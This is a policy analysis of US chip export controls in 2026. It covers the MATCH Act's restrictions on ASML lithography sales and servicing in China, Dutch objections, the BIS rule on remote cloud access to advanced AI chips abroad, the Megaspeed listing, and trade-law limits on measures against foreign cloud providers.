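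Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two kinds of restriction in the bill. One would stop sales of certain machines to anyone in China. Lawmakers dropped some etching tools from this group, leaving immersion lithography machines. The other would restrict selling to five named companies and servicing their machines: SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the foundry Hua Hong. This second restriction would cover all their subsidiaries and affiliates, so a listed company could not buy a machine for an old factory and move it to an advanced one.

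The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 22 April. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives officials more time and more choice than the original:

- Within 90 days, they must identify the machines and parts that no country of concern can make in volume at a comparable standard, and the factories that make advanced chips there.
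- They must begin talks with the allied governments at once and report on them within 120 days.
- Within 240 days, they must either certify that every allied supplier country has adopted matching controls or give Congress a list of those that have not.
- Unless they can certify all of them, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to tools from the listed countries.
- Commerce can postpone the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply.

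The Senate bill kept the 150 days but allowed an extension of up to 90, for a total of 240. If the president signed the act in late December 2026, the American controls could begin as early as May 2027 under the Senate's timetable and as late as October under the House committee's.

The committee's text also shows how Commerce would reach a machine assembled in the Netherlands. Commerce could claim jurisdiction over the machine itself or restrict the use of an essential American part inside it. The text suggests that officials look at deep ultraviolet light sources, and ASML makes its own in San Diego. Commerce could also end the exemptions for allied countries. Few modern machines would fall outside the definition of covered items, which includes any foreign product with more than "zero percent" controlled American content and any product with a chip presumably made with American technology.

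An ally could end the American controls at any time by adopting its own. If officials later found that the ally had weakened its controls, they would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. Commerce would also have to write to the chief executives of the affected companies to explain their obligations and the penalties. The House committee's version of the act would expire after five years, so the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* overstated that version's permanence when it warned that the act would make American policy "almost immutable" because no president could loosen the controls alone.

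### Repairs and stockpiles

Servicing may matter more than new sales. A lithography machine needs spare parts, software and regular maintenance by people who know it well. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies do so, according to ChinaTalk. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, IO+ reports, so a ban on new sales would be slow to affect them. Without ASML's engineers, Chinese factories would start producing more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months.

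ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing could reduce the company's revenue by 14% to 15% and its operating income by 16% to 17%. The lost revenue would equal almost three-quarters of what ASML expects to earn from China this year, which is 20% of its total revenue. The estimate presumably includes lost machine sales as well as repairs, because customers are unlikely to buy machines that ASML is not allowed to fix. Servicing and upgrades for customers worldwide brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of ASML's sales, according to Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech*.

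Lawmakers have since softened the servicing provision. Eastland reported on 4 December that companies would need American permission to service restricted tools, rather than face an outright ban. How much this helps ASML depends on how officials treat its applications. The Senate's original bill also provided for licences, but with a policy of refusing them. Under the House committee's text, officials are expected to certify each year that servicing requests face the same presumption of denial as sales. If the final law keeps either standard, ASML will seldom get permission to service these tools.

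### The defence bill

Supporters are trying to pass the MATCH Act as part of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. *US House passes defense authorization bill* (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026) reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, and that Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before. Leaders of both chambers later agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two other bills on chip exports to the final package.

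In early December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the three bills the last approval they needed, according to Eastland. Her unnamed sources said the bills had changed very little. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it, so the number of days for allies and the standard for servicing licences could still differ from the April versions. The White House could also still ask for changes. Last year, Nvidia and the White House had a different chip measure removed from the defence bill at this stage.

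### The Dutch objections and the sponsors' reply

The Dutch government has campaigned against the act more openly than against any earlier American control. It told Politico in November that the act's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the act. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He feared that ASML might be unable to do any business in China.

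By December, Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten was calling the restrictions "extremely unwise", and the Dutch parliament had written to Congress. Dutch lawmakers argued that Washington could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

One Dutch complaint is about who decides. The Netherlands already requires licences for some immersion machines and prefers to judge sales case by case. Under the act it could still issue a licence, but ASML would need an American one as well. Another complaint is that the United States lets Nvidia sell some AI chips to China while telling its allies to stop selling the tools to make them. "That doesn't add up," Sjoerdsma said. This complaint is fair, but it may soon be out of date, because another measure in the defence package would block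 sales to China of AI chips more advanced than the H200 for at least 18 months.

The third complaint is that the act could backfire. Dassen has argued that it would speed up China's work on its own machines. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, disagrees. He said China cannot make its own chips without these tools and "likely won't be able to for years to come" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). Both could be right. Beijing is already paying for Chinese lithography machines whatever Washington does, but a Chinese chipmaker that can still get ASML's machines has little reason to struggle with a worse Chinese one. If chipmakers lost access to ASML, they would put up with the faults in local machines, giving Chinese toolmakers the customers they lack now, but the chipmakers would have several bad years. Congress is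 betting that those years matter most, because AI is advancing so quickly.

The sponsors also say the current system is unfair. John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman from Michigan, said the act would "create a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. When American companies must leave a Chinese factory and their foreign competitors may stay, the Americans lose business and China loses very little. This is a good argument for shared controls, but it doesn't settle who should set them. Washington could also equalize the rules by loosening its own. The House committee's text rules that out, since under it officials are to hold the allies to American standards.

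If the act becomes law, the Dutch government plans both to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU. The Dutch would have a plausible case under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, because the American controls would end as soon as the Netherlands changed its policy. The EU could also add the act to its Blocking Statute. ASML would then break European law if it obeyed the American controls, but could lose access to its light sources if it ignored them.

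A Dutch court refused to enforce a similar American order in the geophone case of 1982, when the goods had no American parts. ASML's machines do contain American parts, which strengthens the legal case for the MATCH Act and gives ASML a practical reason to comply even if a Dutch judge rules in its favor. Relying on American parts also gives ASML a reason to buy the next generation of them from other countries. The Japanese company Gigaphoton already makes deep ultraviolet light sources, but ASML would still have to remove the other American parts and find chips made without American tools.

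## Reaching foreign cloud providers

A cloud provider can serve customers without shipping them anything, whereas ASML has to ship a machine before a Chinese factory can use it. An engineer in Shanghai can log in to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on the American chips there and download the result.

BIS first advised that this business lay outside its rules in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It took the same view of software on American servers, as long as foreign users could not download it. This position did little harm while companies rented computers for tasks such as payroll, but it became a serious gap once the United States stopped selling its best chips to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten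 largest importers of advanced American AI chips, although some of those chips may have gone on to China, according to National Law Review.

BIS first tried to narrow the gap. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use. BIS could add a foreign company to the Entity List for training models with such uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China required buyers there to screen for unauthorised remote users, according to the Federal Register notice. Neither measure stopped a Malaysian provider from renting chips to an ordinary Chinese company.

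### The rule of November 2026

Accounts of the rule that followed give different dates because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it in stages. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. BIS filed the text for public inspection on the 16th, and the Federal Register published it on the 19th, when it took effect, as Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirm. The press release describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads that unusual phrase as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

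The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of the 22 countries in Country Group D:5. Computing power rented by a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts towards the threshold. BIS will judge applications case by case.

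The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later begins to provide that much computing power to covered companies, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips within the country, and whoever has the chips needs a licence. That includes an operator that had no part in importing them and an American cloud company with a data centre abroad. Sellers that ship without a licence generally have to warn their buyers about this requirement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

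The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Malaysia can therefore rent the same chips in Virginia without breaking this rule. American officials can at least subpoena an operator in Virginia, but a Malaysian provider could fairly complain that the rule sends its customers to its American competitors.

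Under the weapons statutes, the word "knowingly" can protect a seller that deliberately avoided asking questions. BIS has made that defence much harder for chip sellers. It expects a seller to obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

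The checks also have to go beyond paying customers, since the rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a covered company. Holland & Knight explain that this includes a customer from another country that trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A French developer that rents chips in Malaysia and sells its model to a bank in Shanghai might count. The data centre's operator would have trouble finding out about the bank, because it can't see who buys the developer's model.

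Providers that were already serving covered companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date (by 17 February 2027) to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Because the licence must be granted, not just applied for, by the deadline, a provider's business may depend on how quickly BIS processes its application.

The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS considers these systems a smaller threat to national security. The exemption is narrow because the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese shopping site could rent chips to decide which shoes to show a customer, but would lose the exemption if the same system also wrote the product descriptions. An operator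 that can see only how busy its chips are may be unable to tell these two uses apart.

### Counting to 12 million

Total processing performance (TPP) combines a chip's maximum speed with the length of the numbers it works on, and aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it takes 334 of them to pass the threshold, compared with 758 of the older H100. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have let a customer import more than twice that much computing power each year without a licence.

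The count includes only the computing power available to covered companies. Suppose a provider rents a Chinese company 200 B200 chips at one site and 140 at another. The first group comes to 7.2 million and the second to 5.04 million, both below the threshold. Their total of 12.24 million exceeds it, but the provider must add them together only if the sites are linked. BIS defines linked data centres as sites whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". A digital connection is enough, but two sites that share only an owner and a billing department are probably not linked.

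A provider could therefore stay below the threshold by keeping its sites apart. A Chinese developer could also rent 300 B200 chips from each of ten unrelated providers. It would have trouble training a large model on them, since the chips would have to exchange data constantly, but it could easily use them to run a finished model for its customers.

The threshold also measures capacity rather than use. A company that rents 330 B200 chips for a year appears to be below it, while one that rents 340 for a week is above it, even though the first does about 50 times as much computing.

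BIS says that an older control, from October 2023, also applies and requires a licence if a covered company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, however small the data centre is. The table compares the two tests for a provider with B200 chips and one Chinese customer.

| Chips the customer uses | Aggregate TPP | Share of capacity | New test | 2023 test, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
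| 200 of 1,000 at one site, 140 of 1,000 at another, not linked | 7.2m and 5.04m | 20% and 14% | No licence | No licence |
| The same, but linked | 12.24m | 17% | Licence | No licence |
| 200 of 300 at a single site | 7.2m | 67% | No licence | Licence |
| 3,000 of 10,000 at a single site | 108m | 30% | Licence | No licence |

A small provider that checks only the new threshold could therefore still be in trouble.

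### Five countries and a threat to their exports

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Buyers with an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. An American cloud company can therefore equip a new data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, as a Malaysian competitor must. Holland & Knight describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

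In the summary at the start of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened to close the American market. It wrote that Commerce would watch for "countries that tolerate evasion", and mentioned import restrictions on those countries, Entity List designations for the companies involved, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower status in the American export-control system.

If the United States restricted imports from Malaysia, Malaysian makers of electronics, rubber gloves and furniture would bear the losses, though none of them rent out computing power. A data centre that had evaded the rule would lose nothing, because its service doesn't pass through customs. The threat of restrictions could work only if it led the Malaysian government to supervise the country's data centres more closely.

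The week before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Private American pressure may have contributed to this decision, but the published threat came too late to have caused it.

BIS cited no statute for the import restrictions in that passage, and Commerce could not impose them alone. The export-control law behind the rule does not authorise import bans. The other options all have problems:

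- Under IEEPA, the president could declare an emergency over remote access and prohibit imports from the country, but since the Supreme Court's ruling he could not impose a tariff.
- Section 232 covers imports that threaten national security. Malaysian gloves do not become dangerous because a data centre in Malaysia has Chinese customers.
- Under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US Trade Representative can restrict imports from a country whose unreasonable policies burden American commerce. Officials would have to show that the country's tolerance of evasion harmed American trade and not only American security.

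All five countries are members of the World Trade Organization and could challenge the restrictions there. The United States would have trouble proving an emergency in its relations with Singapore or Brazil comparable to a threat of war. BIS and the other agencies on its committee can carry out the Entity List threat themselves, so companies have more reason to take it seriously.

### Whether BIS had the authority

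The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control goods, software and technology, but does not mention computing time. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict access to chips through cloud services, and Congress described the bill as expanding the bureau's authority. The bill had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law, and finds it unclear whether the 2018 Act supports every part of the rule. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

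BIS can answer that it is regulating the chip, not the rental. This argument works best for new shipments, because export officials have always asked what a buyer will do with an item. They can refuse a licence for a chip that will be rented to a Chinese company, just as they can for one that will go into a missile.

The argument is weaker when a data centre already has the chips and takes on a new customer. The 2018 act defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. BIS can argue that a data centre makes such a change when it switches from Malaysian customers to Chinese ones. The provider can reply that it is still the end user of its chips, and that BIS advised for years that selling computing capacity was not an export.

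The 90-day deadline has the least legal support. If a provider served a Chinese company before 19 November and simply continues to do so, it is hard to see what it has transferred. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not specify which prohibition the new licence would lift. But BIS threatened these providers only with future restrictions on exports to them, which it could impose through the Entity List anyway. A provider that wants more American chips therefore has good reason to apply for the licence even if WilmerHale is right.

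BIS's reading of the 2023 control is more aggressive because it would make past business illegal. The control covers chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a covered country. In the new rule, BIS wrote that this wording had always covered chips that such a company bought through others or used remotely as the main customer. BIS advised companies that had violated the control to report themselves.

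The word "for" supports a broader reading than "to" would. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) also told exporters to keep applying for licences for chips "for" such companies. But it told bona fide data centre operators that they did not have to stop their ongoing activities if they otherwise complied with the rules. And in its May 2025 policy statement, BIS treated work involving a data centre used mainly by a Chinese company only as a red flag for military use, which would be strange if it believed then that such a data centre already needed a licence.

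Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". A court would probably hesitate to punish a company that had relied on BIS's published advice. Companies still have to decide whether to report conduct that may not have been a violation, and BIS may treat them more harshly later if they don't report it.

Few foreign cloud providers are likely to sue. The 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a challenger would probably have to show that the bureau had clearly exceeded its powers. A provider that depends on BIS for licences also has reason to avoid suing it.

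### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how slowly the existing tools can work. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises the account of the case that the Departments of Commerce and Justice gave in a joint statement in November 2026. The later dates in the table come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) and from the listing rule, described in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

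| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | American authorities open an investigation into possible export-control violations |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list |
| Later | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| 10 November 2026 | Megaspeed is still not on the Entity List |
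| 17 November 2026 | Commerce and Justice publish their joint statement |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files the rule listing Megaspeed and six other companies, with immediate effect |
| 25 November 2026 | Scheduled publication in the Federal Register |

The seven companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS listed them because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but it did not find that any of them had done so. By default, BIS will refuse any licence to supply them. Megaspeed, one of the seven, said it obeys American export rules. Another, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake and denied ever diverting restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

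With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS had to name the related companies separately, and any subsidiary that it overlooked could keep buying.

The reason the listing took two years is not public. The criminal investigation may have contributed to the delay, because a listing can warn a suspect and make evidence harder to collect. Commerce may also have avoided new listings during the truce with China. Fakti.bg reports that the department had not added any company to the list since October 2025.

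Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, so the government's action added less than it seems to, though it also covers indirect sales and other American suppliers. The listing lets Megaspeed keep the chips it already has and does not forbid anyone to rent them. Without American parts and software updates, Megaspeed will find it harder to maintain its servers, but chips can work for years with little attention. Cutting off a cloud provider's supplies is therefore much more effective before it has filled its data centre.

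An import ban would have been useless against Megaspeed, which has no goods to bring into the United States. To exclude a cloud provider from the market, the government has to stop Americans from using or paying for its service.

### A provider without American chips

Some providers could avoid all these export controls by not using American technology. Chinese chips are not an easy way to do so. BIS based its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips on a broader position that any advanced AI chip designed by a company headquartered in China is likely to be subject to American rules, wherever it was made (Wiley Rein, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance*, 2025). But BIS has little to take away from a Malaysian provider that never intends to buy anything American, and chips made without any American tools would be outside the bureau's reach altogether.

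The United States could then fall back on market exclusion through a ban on serving American customers, a procurement ban or exclusion from the financial system.

To ban a foreign cloud provider from serving American customers, the government would issue orders to the customers, because cloud services don't pass through customs. Under IEEPA, the president could prohibit Americans from signing or carrying out contracts with the provider. If the provider had ties to China or another foreign adversary, Commerce could instead use the supply-chain rules it used against Kaspersky. The provider's best argument against an IEEPA order would be that the act exempts information and informational materials, an exemption judges relied on in 2020 when they halted orders against TikTok. Renting out processors is less like publishing than running TikTok is, but a provider that also hosts websites or videos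 might win a partial exemption.

Some foreign providers would lose a great deal if barred from the American market. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, signed a $17.4 billion contract in 2025 to supply Microsoft with computing power. But companies like this buy Nvidia's chips, so the United States can already put pressure on them through their chip supply. The providers most likely to use Chinese chips are those with mostly Chinese customers, and they have few American sales to lose.

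The ban could also violate the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the WTO's counterpart to its rules on goods. Under GATS, a government promises market access only for the kinds of service it lists, and the American list includes computer services. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled against the United States over online gambling. It found that the American list covered gambling and that a total ban on supplying a listed service from abroad amounts to a quota of zero. A ban on a single provider is less certain to count as a quota. However, GATS also requires equal treatment among members, as the rules on goods do, and a Malaysian company could argue that the United States still lets similar Japanese companies in.

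The security exception in GATS resembles the one for goods, but its military category fits a cloud provider better because it covers services that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. The United States could use it to defend a ban on a provider that trains models for the Chinese army. The category would not cover a provider that serves a commercial chatbot company, and that provider's government could also point out that the United States lets Chinese companies rent the same computing power from data centres on American soil.

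A procurement ban carries much less legal risk. The main duties in GATS do not apply to government purchases, and the United States left "teleprocessing and timesharing" services, an old term for renting computer time, out of its commitments under the procurement agreement. But the ban would achieve little, because federal agencies buy almost all their cloud services from American companies. Section 5949 will probably have much the same effect as a ban on some providers from December 2027, since it covers IT services that include chips from SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips.

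Congress could strengthen the ban by extending it to contractors that use the provider, as Part B of section 889 does for Huawei's equipment. That would affect private trade in computer services, so the provider's government could argue that GATS applies after all.

Financial exclusion can reach a provider regardless of which chips it uses or where its customers live. The Treasury could block the provider's assets or threaten the foreign banks that serve it. This would hurt most during construction, because a large data centre costs billions of dollars before it earns anything, and few international banks would lend to a company that might lose access to dollars. Once the centre is built, a provider whose Chinese customers pay in yuan would be much safer, as Bank of Kunlun was. GATS forbids restrictions on payments for the services on a member's list, so the United States would again have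 to rely on the security exception.

| Measure | Who has to obey | Loss to a provider with Chinese chips and customers | Position under trade law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on serving American customers | American companies and consumers | Very little | Probably a breach, unless the provider supplies an army |
| Procurement ban | Federal agencies | Almost nothing | Mostly outside the rules |
| Procurement ban extended to contractors | Agencies and their contractors | Little, unless it also wants Western customers | Open to challenge |
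| Financial exclusion | American banks, and foreign banks that need dollars | Large during construction, smaller afterwards | Probably a breach, with the same exception |

A threat to the banks would also deter them from financing lawful projects. A bank considering a loan to a new data centre in Malaysia cannot know who will rent the chips in five years, so it might refuse any borrower that accepts Chinese customers, even customers that only want to run an online shop.
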